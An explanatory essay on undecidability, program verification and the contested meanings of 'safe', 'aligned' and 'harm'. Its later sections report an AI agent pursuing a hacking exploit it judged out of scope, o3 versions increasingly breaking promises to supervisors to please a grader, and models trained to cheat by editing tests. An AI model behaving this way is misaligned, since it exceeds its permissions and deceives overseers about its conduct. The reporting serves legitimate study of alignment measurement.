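In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans distinguishes being a virus from being malicious, which he calls "highly subjective". For example, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages may be malware, an ad blocker the computer's owner wants, or something the user knowingly accepted as a trade-off. A halting oracle could determine whether the program ever copies itself into another program, but not whether it is malicious.

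Cohen pointed out that people can detect any particular virus, although some other virus will evade whatever detector they build. For example, if a virus marks infected files with the line 1234567, a scanner can look for that line. The virus's author can then change the line to 123456, and the scanner's author can respond. Cohen concluded that defenders need a decidable definition of suspicious behaviour, and that they may have to accept both false alarms and missed viruses. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review several other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including how to detect behaviour that starts only after some trigger, and discuss what analysts can do in practice.

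Cohen also warned that some cautious security policies make a system less and less usable for sharing, and may end up completely isolating its users from one another. One such policy gives every new file the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, so files drift towards the lowest level over time, even if nothing is wrong with them.

### Proofs about particular programs

People can prove that a particular program has an undecidable property, even though no program can check for that property in general. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with memory and hardware. Klein (2009) reports a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code, which is about 10,000 lines long, does what its specification describes. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports that the proof took about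 200,000 lines of proof script and 11 person-years.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. For some versions of seL4, the developers have since proved that the machine code also matches the specification, so the proofs for those versions no longer rely on that assumption. They have also proved *integrity*, which means that a program running on seL4 can't change data without permission.

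seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust. This includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the hardware. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing channels, through which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers also assume that their proof checker works. Such assumptions can fail, as in July 2026, when Openwall (2026) reports that a bug led the Lean proof checker to accept a false proof.

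The developers of the seL4 kernel say that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where its verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is good evidence that the proofs prevent mistakes, and that people should look for the remaining mistakes in whatever the proofs assume.

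CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes CompCert's machine-checked proof of *semantic preservation* for a realistic subset of the C language, which means that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies. The proof assumes that its mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate, and it doesn't cover source code whose behaviour C leaves undefined. It also doesn't show that the source code is any good, so if a programmer writes a program that deletes the wrong file, the compiled version will delete it too.

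seL4's developers quote a study in which researchers spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they couldn't find any wrong translations.

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave in the same way. Cohen proved this even for two versions of the same virus. Yet CompCert's proof covers infinitely many pairs, each consisting of a source program and its translation. CompCert doesn't have to compare arbitrary programs, because it produces the translation from the source program in a series of steps, and its developers have proved that each step preserves behaviour.

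Companies now use such proofs in commercial software. According to Lean (2026), Amazon's cloud service protects people's privacy with a program that adds random noise, and the proofs about that program run to more than 12,000 lines. Microsoft is also verifying a new version of its main cryptographic library.

### Building from parts and checking outputs

Melo and colleagues propose to build AI systems in a similar way, by combining models and operations from a finite set that people have proved to be aligned. A program can list all the resulting systems, and all of them are aligned, even though no program can decide alignment in general.

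The proofs have to cover the operations that combine programs as well as the programs themselves. Running one program after another preserves "always halts", because if both programs halt, so does the combination. It doesn't preserve "never reveals the whole password", because one program may reveal the first half and the other the second half.

Melo and colleagues also describe a simple filter that can be added to any model m that always halts:

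```
filtered(i):
    o = m(i)
    if judge accepts o for input i:
        return o
    else:
        return dummy(i)
```

Here `dummy(i)` is an output that the judge function is known to accept for input i, such as a polite refusal. The judge function therefore accepts the filtered system's output on every input, whatever m does.

This doesn't contradict the undecidability of alignment, because the filter never determines whether m was aligned. It replaces only the answers that fail the judge, so if m already satisfied the judge on every input, all its answers stay the same. Evans describes disarming viruses in a similar way, by redirecting every change a program makes to a file into a temporary copy and deleting the copy when the program ends. The program can't permanently infect anything, whether or not it was a virus, but it also can't save a letter the user has written.

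The filter slows the system down because the judge has to run on every answer, and its dummy outputs make the system less accurate. If the judge rejects everything m produces, the user gets only refusals.

Somebody has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. They note that the same method can make a system provably misaligned, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge. One of their examples is a model that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. A filter can force every output to be between 0 and 1, as a probability must be, but this doesn't make the model any better at recognizing cats.

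Agents are harder to filter than models that give a single answer. An agent's loop may never end, and the agent may send messages and edit files before it gives a final answer, so the judge would have to approve each action before it happens. The judge would also need a record of earlier actions, since two messages that are acceptable on their own may each contain half of a password.

Programming languages also combine checks made before a program runs with checks made while it runs. Python, for example, runs its version of the if-expression above and returns 5, because it checks the types only when it reaches the addition. In *Hybrid Type Checking*, Flanagan proposes checking in advance where possible and at run time where necessary. Run-time checks reject fewer good programs, but users may discover an error only when the program stops partway through.

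### When the check replaces the concept

People can gradually start using the name of an undecidable property for the decidable property they check instead. The PL Enthusiast's *What is type safety* explains that the meaning of "type safety" depends on how a language defines its type system. Li and colleagues similarly say that each type system has its own notion of going wrong. A programmer who asks whether some code is type-safe may therefore want to know only whether it passes the type checker.

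A language designer can remove a kind of error by changing what counts as one. *Do Expressive Programming Languages Always Have Undefined Behavior* describes how to design a language in which every operation always has a defined result. No program in such a language can have undefined behaviour, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property that every program shares. JavaScript similarly defines a result for adding a number to text. It joins the two as text, so 3 + '5' gives '35'. The program doesn't crash, but the programmer's mistake remains, and a customer who owes 8 euros may get a bill for 35.

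The original concept of a type error has survived because people still need it to complain that a checker is unfair, and designers need it to count a new type system as progress when it accepts more error-free programs. People don't always drift towards concepts that are easier to check. In everyday speech, "virus" now covers almost any malicious software, whether or not it copies itself, which makes the word harder to apply than Cohen's definition.

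The word "safe" may lose its original meaning more easily than "type error". Anyone can run the if-expression and see that the checker was too cautious, but the harm done by an AI system may be rare or slow to appear. If a company releases every system that passes its tests and seldom investigates what happens afterwards, its engineers may come to use "safe" to mean "passes our tests". Undecidability would be part of the reason they relied on tests, but they would have changed how they use the word, and they could change it back once they noticed.

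### What "verified safe" asserts

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove a program correct, because what happens when it runs depends on the processor, the memory and ultimately physics. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, replies that this argument confuses what he calls *program* and *code*. A program is a mathematical object that people can prove theorems about. Code is what runs on a machine, where a faulty chip or stray radiation can make it misbehave.

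Even a proof about a program requires a choice of mathematical model. Hähnle's example is a short Java procedure that takes a whole number and returns the number plus one. In ordinary arithmetic, the result is always larger than the input. But Java stores the number in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647, and adding one to that gives −2,147,483,648.

Hähnle says that most verification tools let people use ordinary whole numbers anyway, because programmers usually intend such procedures only for values that fit. A proof that the result is always larger is valid in that model, but it could mislead anyone who applies it to the machine. What a proof shows therefore depends on what Hähnle calls the *application context*, which determines the details the model includes. He accuses some vendors of blurring the distinction between program and code by suggesting that the code on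 a customer's computer is secure when they have analysed only some security aspects of some programs.

Hähnle considers the gap between program and code small in practice because the tools that turn one into the other introduce very few errors. Experience mostly supports this, but errors do occur in that gap. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. According to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the test found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed was correct. It also found a way to make the program stop responding to users. No proof had ruled this out because the specification did not cover it.

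Mistakes in the specification are a separate problem from the gap between program and code. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* notes that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Heiser (2026) adds that nobody can formally prove that a specification meets all of people's expectations, because those expectations are informal. People can still prove that it has particular properties they want, such as integrity, which seL4's developers proved for their specification.

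People sometimes disagree about whether a mistake in a specification counts against a claim of verification. In February 2026 the company Cryspen said that nobody had found bugs in the verified code of its cryptographic library. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof. If "verified code" means code that matches its specification, the two specification errors don't refute Cryspen's claim. But customers who want secure encryption need the specification to be right as well.

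"Verified safe" therefore means that a program meets a written safety specification, given a model of the machine and a list of assumptions. The specification may not cover every harm people care about, and the machine may not behave like the model. Suppose an AI agent runs on a correctly configured seL4 system and has no permission to change a hospital's patient records. The integrity proof guarantees, under its assumptions, that the agent can't change them, even though nobody has proved anything about the agent itself. But if the agent has permission to send messages, the proof doesn't rule out that it will persuade a nurse to change the records.

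## What people can still dispute when a system's behaviour is fully known

Even with a proof that a program meets its specification, people can still disagree about whether the specification describes a safe or aligned system. Such disagreements are easiest to study in a system so simple that nobody needs a proof to know what it will do.

### A device with ten buttons

Suppose that a care home gives a resident, a widow with a poor memory, a device with ten buttons. The device stores one response for each button and can do nothing else:

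| Button | Response |
|---|---|
| What time is breakfast? | "At eight." |
| What time is lunch? | "At half past twelve." |
| Where is the garden? | "Through the blue door." |
| Turn on the radio | Turns on the radio |
| Call a nurse | Rings the nurses' station |
| Call my daughter | Dials her daughter's number |
| Bring me a pudding | Orders one from the kitchen |
| Does this scarf suit me? | "It's very colourful." |
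| Is my husband coming today? | "Not today." |
| Switch off | Switches itself off until morning |

Suppose also that we know everything that will happen as a result. The resident's husband died six years ago. Whenever somebody tells her, she grieves as if for the first time, and by evening she has forgotten again. She tends to press the pudding button an hour after lunch, when she has forgotten that she already had a pudding. She always eats the second one, and the sugar makes her ill.

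We know all ten of the system's responses, so nothing about its behaviour is left to verify. If somebody supplies a judge function, a program can apply it to all ten in a moment. Melo and colleagues describe the same check for neural networks with fixed-length inputs, but those networks usually have too many possible inputs for the check to be feasible.

The resident's daughter, the home's manager and a nurse may still disagree about whether the device is aligned. Undecidability can't explain this, because they are arguing about one device and already know its every response, so even a halting oracle would add nothing to what they know.

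### Two notions under one word

The manager says the device is aligned because it does what the resident tells it to. The daughter says it isn't, because the second pudding makes her mother ill. They agree about what the device does and what happens next, so they may mean different things by "aligned".

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression means. In William James's classic example, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People arguing over whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to dispute once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". He goes round the squirrel in the sense of passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

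To detect such disputes, Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and asking the parties to state their disagreement without it. The manager can say "it obeys her", the daughter can say "it makes her ill", and each accepts the other's statement. If they find nothing else to disagree about, their dispute was verbal. They could then speak of "aligned₁" and "aligned₂", much as Bridgman wanted a separate name for each test, though their names would distinguish requirements for the device rather than ways of checking it.

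A verbal dispute can still have consequences. If the supplier's contract promises an "aligned" device, the meaning of "aligned" in the contract has to be settled before anyone can say whether the supplier has kept it. Chalmers mentions contracts and laws as cases where words matter in this way.

Researchers use "aligned" in more than two senses. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system might be aligned with. They give different verdicts on the second pudding:

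| Target | What it requires of the device | The second pudding |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Do what she tells it to do | Aligned, since she asked for it |
| Expressed intentions | Do what she means it to do | Not aligned, since she means to have the one pudding she is due |
| Revealed preferences | Do what her behaviour shows she prefers | Aligned, since she always eats it |
| Informed preferences | Do what she would want if she were rational and informed | Not aligned, if she would rather stay well |
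| Interests | Do what is best for her | Not aligned, if the illness outweighs the pleasure |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do | Depends on how much her freedom to choose matters compared with her health |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that the AI literature often confuses these targets. They are easy to confuse because they agree in simple cases. A device that turns on the radio when the resident wants music probably satisfies all six.

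According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers rely heavily on preferences in practice, for example by giving people what their clicks suggest they want, although what people click on may not benefit them. *Position* (2024) lists further objections to revealed preferences, including that people sometimes prefer things that harm them. It reports that Gabriel considers values the best target so far, but that somebody would still have to decide which values to use and who chooses them.

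That decision involves more than a choice of words. The manager and the daughter could agree on all six verdicts in the table and still disagree about which device the home should buy.

### Borderline cases and disagreements about values

Even if everyone at the home agrees that an aligned device must not dodge questions, they may be unsure whether "It's very colourful" counts as dodging. The reply is true and the resident takes it as a compliment, but it doesn't say whether the scarf suits her. If the ordinary meaning of "dodge" doesn't settle the matter, the device is also a borderline case of "aligned". More testing won't help, whichever theory of vagueness is right. Chalmers treats disputes of this kind as verbal. If two people agree on a man's exact height but not on whether he is tall, they disagree only about the word "tall", even if that word has a hidden sharp boundary.

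The reply about the husband causes a different kind of dispute. The nurse thinks "Not today" is the right thing to say, because it is true and spares the resident from learning of his death again every afternoon. The daughter thinks it deceives her mother, who deserves to know that she is a widow. Both use "aligned" to mean that the device treats the resident as it ought to, so if we ban the word, they will still disagree about how the device ought to answer. If we also ban "ought", they will continue the same disagreement using "right" or "should".

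According to Chalmers, a disagreement is usually verbal if people can't restate it without the disputed word. But some concepts may be so basic that no simpler terms are available, and he thinks the moral "ought" is plausibly one of them. The nurse and the daughter can therefore have a real disagreement even though they agree about everything the device does and causes.

Philosophers call concepts that attract such disagreements "essentially contested". Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasts these disagreements with ordinary disputes, in which people assume they agree about how to use the word. If two people disagree about whether a picture is in oils or tempera, they still agree on what would make each of them right. People can't assume this with words like "art" and "democracy", which lead to what Gallie called "endless disputes about their proper uses". The reference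 article *Essentially contested concept* explains that these disputes concern the core of a concept and not only its borderlines, which distinguishes them from vagueness.

"Aligned" fits this description imperfectly when it refers to values. Gallie also required that the parties trace the concept back to an original example whose authority they all accept, as rival churches trace "Christian" back to the early church. Nobody can point to an original aligned system. The disputed part of the word's meaning probably comes from older words such as "good" and "ought".

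The nurse and the daughter agree that a device that insulted the resident would not be aligned, and each recognizes the other's reasons as relevant. This suggests that the word "aligned" has content, even though they disagree about how to apply it. It doesn't prove that one of them is right. Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts, and if they are correct, there may be no fact about which reply is better. The arguments for that view come from ethics, and the halting problem doesn't affect them.

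### "Not well defined" and "not solvable"

These distinctions bear on Großmann's claims that alignment isn't well defined and that, where people can specify a concrete notion of it, it isn't solvable, partly because of undecidability.

The second claim is incompatible with the strongest reading of the first, on which "aligned" has no content. The proofs of undecidability need at least one clearly aligned system and one clearly misaligned one, so they can't apply to a word with no content. Both claims can be true if people dispute only the remaining cases, but then "not well defined" means only that the word is ambiguous, vague or contested. Großmann doesn't contradict himself, since he offers the second claim for cases where somebody has already specified a target. But a reader who applies both claims to the same notion of alignment has to accept that the notion has some content.

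Großmann divides the problem of definition into three parts: choosing a target (*normative*), finding out what people want and what an action will lead to (*epistemic*), and dealing with targets that change (*dynamic*). Our assumptions about the ten-button device removed the epistemic problem, but the other two remain. The epistemic problem seems out of place in an argument about definition. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company with a protein interaction, and a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction later emerges. Whether the help was aligned may depend on facts that nobody knew. But the phrase "is the heaviest fish in this lake" has a clear meaning even though nobody knows the facts that determine which fish it describes.

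Another of Großmann's examples does reveal an ambiguity. In it, an AI system invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later contribute to severe harm. The system was aligned if alignment depends on what people intended and knew at the time, but not if it depends on eventual consequences. Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what a person could have known. This recommendation is about how to use the word, and it is sensible because otherwise people could call any bad outcome "misalignment" afterwards.

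The recommended usage also fits how investigators talk. Großmann cites a report in which the evaluation group METR used the term "misalignment incident" for a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the AI agents had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agent departed from what people intended, regardless of how much damage followed.

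Suppose the device's puddings gradually gave the resident a stronger taste for sugar. Even if we knew exactly how her wishes had changed, we would still have to decide whether "what she prefers" refers to her earlier wishes or her later ones. Großmann calls it *performative target shift* when an AI system alters the preferences and values by which people judge it.

### What counts as safe

"Safe" has a similar range of meanings. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from a standard definition in safety engineering, that a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity, and the harms that count are those to health, property and the environment. Even a full record of a system's effects wouldn't settle whether it is safe in this sense, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable,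 and Fearnley and Habli say that such decisions involve value judgements.

Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk of What?* that the word "safe" has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and threats to human survival, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They describe growing pressure to widen the definition, especially to cover the ways AI can reinforce systemic harms.

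*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a much weaker standard. It counts an artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI system that can do most of what people can do) as "safe" if the probability that it will kill over a billion people once deployed is at most one half. A system with a 10% chance of doing so is safe by this definition, although no safety engineer would approve it. Nobody who knew both definitions would think the writer and the engineer disagreed about the system.

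Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to the field of AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. People in the field often talk as if it dealt only with catastrophes from future systems, which pushes work on bias and privacy to the margins. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical arguments about whether advanced AI would seek power.

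Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept it would be best to have, rather than settling the matter by studying how people use the phrase. The concept should explain what unites the field's central research and should help to reduce harm. Chalmers borrows the name "the ethics of terminology" for questions of this kind, and gives the astronomers' dispute over whether Pluto is a planet as an example. One answer to such a dispute can be better than another, even though the dispute is about a word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts take part in political discussions.

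### What counts as harm

These definitions all rely on the word "harm", and philosophers also disagree about what that means. On the *counterfactual* account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On a *causal* account, an act harms someone if it causes something bad to happen to them. The second pudding harms the resident on both accounts.

The counterfactual and causal accounts of harm disagree when something else would have done the damage anyway. Suppose an AI agent deletes a charity's only list of donors at noon. If it hadn't, another agent would have deleted the list a minute later, and nobody needed the list during that minute. On the counterfactual account the first agent did no harm, because the charity is no worse off than it would otherwise have been, but on the causal account it did, because it caused the loss.

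Most people would side with the causal account here, because the list is gone and something must have harmed the charity. The counterfactual account also seems to count too much as harm. If someone thinks of giving a neighbour a bicycle but then keeps it, the neighbour is worse off than if they had received it, but hardly harmed. In 2022 Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal definition of harm that uses causation and compares the outcome with a default level of wellbeing. People still have to choose that default, and they may choose differently.

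In the charity's case, we know what both agents did and what they would have done. If people stop using the word "harm", they can agree that the first agent caused the loss and that the loss would have happened without it. To that extent, their dispute was about the meaning of "harm". But if the charity sues the first agent's owner, they may still disagree about whether the owner should pay, and avoiding the word won't settle that.

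The containment proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not depend on which account of harm we choose, because their program `HaltHarm` can attack people whom nothing else threatens. But in the charity example, whether the act is harmful on the counterfactual account depends on what the other agent would have done, as well as on the program that performs the act. Applying Rice's theorem to harm therefore requires holding the program's surroundings fixed, so that whether it causes harm depends only on the function it computes.

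### Is alignment only about behaviour?

Rice's theorem covers "aligned" only if alignment depends solely on the function a system computes. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that it does, because safety is about "what the system does, not about its source code". Agarwal makes this true by definition, treating an AI system as a function and giving each function an alignment score. Neither argues against the view that alignment also depends on a system's aims or reasons.

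Suppose the care home buys another device with the same ten buttons. The original looks up its responses in a table. The new one calculates which response the manager would rate most highly, and for every button it gives the same response as the original. The two devices compute the same function, so they have the same semantic properties. But the daughter may say that the new device isn't aligned with her mother, because it is only trying to please the manager. If she is using "aligned" correctly, alignment is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

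Some researchers use related words to describe how a system reaches its decisions as well as what it decides. Großmann mentions a proposal by Keswani and colleagues for "cognitive alignment", which requires a system both to make the same choices as a person and to reason as a person would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that on some accounts, whether an algorithm discriminates depends partly on how it works and not only on its outputs. For example, people may object to a program that considers an applicant's religion, even if doing so never changes its decision.

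A property that isn't semantic may still be undecidable. In 2008 Andrea Asperti extended Rice's theorem to properties that depend on both the function a program computes and, roughly, how fast it computes it. He proved that a non-trivial property is undecidable if it holds for both or neither of any two programs that compute the same function and whose running times on long inputs are within a fixed multiple of each other. One example is whether a program's running time grows no faster than the length of its input. Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen later generalized Rice's theorem to other ways of grouping programs, and used their result to study running time and memory.

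These extensions don't directly cover aims, because two equally fast programs could compute the same function with different aims. A simpler argument may cover them. Suppose one function is so harmless that every program computing it is aligned, whatever happens inside, and another is so harmful that no program computing it is. A program could run a proposed verifier on itself, then compute the harmful function if the verdict is "aligned" and the harmless one if it is "not aligned". The verdict would be wrong either way, as it was for "safe", so alignment would be undecidable even if aims determined which programs computing other functions are aligned.

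Someone who judges alignment only by a system's aims would reject the first supposition. They may think that a program that only ever outputs "hello" is misaligned if it wants to hurt people but has no means of doing so. In that case the argument fails, but this doesn't make alignment decidable. Proving that it is decidable or undecidable would require a definition of "aim" exact enough to determine which programs have which aims, and there is no agreed definition.

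### Measuring what a model is trying to do

The difference between aims and outputs matters in practice because of how companies train AI models. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the tendency to follow the grader *reward-seeking* and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

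They taught models the new information by training them further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. They didn't put it in a prompt, because a model may disbelieve a prompt, or recognize a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. For each comparison, they made two copies of the same model. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what people and graders want but never showed an AI model acting on it. The more the copies' behaviour differs in line with what each learned about the grader's wishes, the more reward-seeking the model is.

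Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from four stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when its wishes conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Results changed relatively little in comparisons that left out the grader.

They also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

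| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Another experiment used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

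To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method identified that party. It usually did, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also depends on the extra training changing only the intended beliefs. Flaws in the documents might exaggerate the grader's influence in every version, but, as Højmark and colleagues point out, they can't explain why that influence grew during training.

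These results turn part of the dispute about aims into a question that experiments can help answer. Suppose one researcher calls the late version of o3 aligned when it keeps its promises, and another says it keeps them only because it expects a reward. They disagree about what the model would do if it expected a reward for breaking them. The 87% is evidence for the second researcher's view.

Reward-seeking in this sense is not obviously a semantic property. Højmark and colleagues define it by how a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and they change those beliefs by changing the model itself. Two models could give the same output on every possible input and still respond differently to the same extra training. The care home's devices differ in the same way. If the manager's tastes change, somebody can update the new device's information about them, which may change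 its behaviour, but the original device has no such information to update.

### A test for disputes

When people disagree about whether a system is safe or aligned, the following steps can help to show what they disagree about:

1. Ask each side to replace the disputed word with a description of what it requires.
2. Ask whether they would still disagree if both had a complete account of the system, including its output on every input, the consequences, and how it would behave after any change to it. If not, they disagree about an open question about the system.
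3. If they would still disagree, ask whether each side accepts the other's claim in its new wording. If so, they disagree about the meaning of the word.
4. If they still disagree, the dispute is probably about values. If neither side knows what to say, they have probably reached a borderline case.

Step 2 ends the dispute over why o3 keeps its promises. It also ends a dispute over whether an agent with a general programming tool will ever delete its owner's files, even though no program can answer that question for every agent. People can rarely obtain the complete account that step 2 describes, partly because of undecidability, but they can see what their dispute is about by imagining that they have it.

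Two engineers disagree about whether a system that never answers is aligned, and their dispute gets as far as step 3. So does the one between the safety engineer and the writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The nurse and the daughter's dispute over "Not today" reaches step 4. A dispute may also have several parts, which people have to test separately.

A dispute that gets past step 3 may still be verbal. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts such as Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed statement, miss some verbal disputes in philosophy.

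The test also doesn't settle whether the new device at the care home really aims to please the manager. Suppose the daughter says it does, and the nurse says it only calculates. They agree about every step of the calculation and about how any change would affect it. If they give up the word "aim", they will turn to "goal" or "trying", which are no clearer. According to Chalmers, a dispute that people can't restate without the disputed word may be verbal, or it may involve a concept too basic to express in other terms. He thinks "conscious" expresses such a concept, whereas Daniel Dennett thought no real question about consciousness is left once we know how a system functions. The dispute about "aim" could be verbal or could involve a basic concept. Step 2 doesn't help, because the daughter thinks a complete account of the device would include its aims, and the nurse thinks there is nothing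 to include but the calculation.
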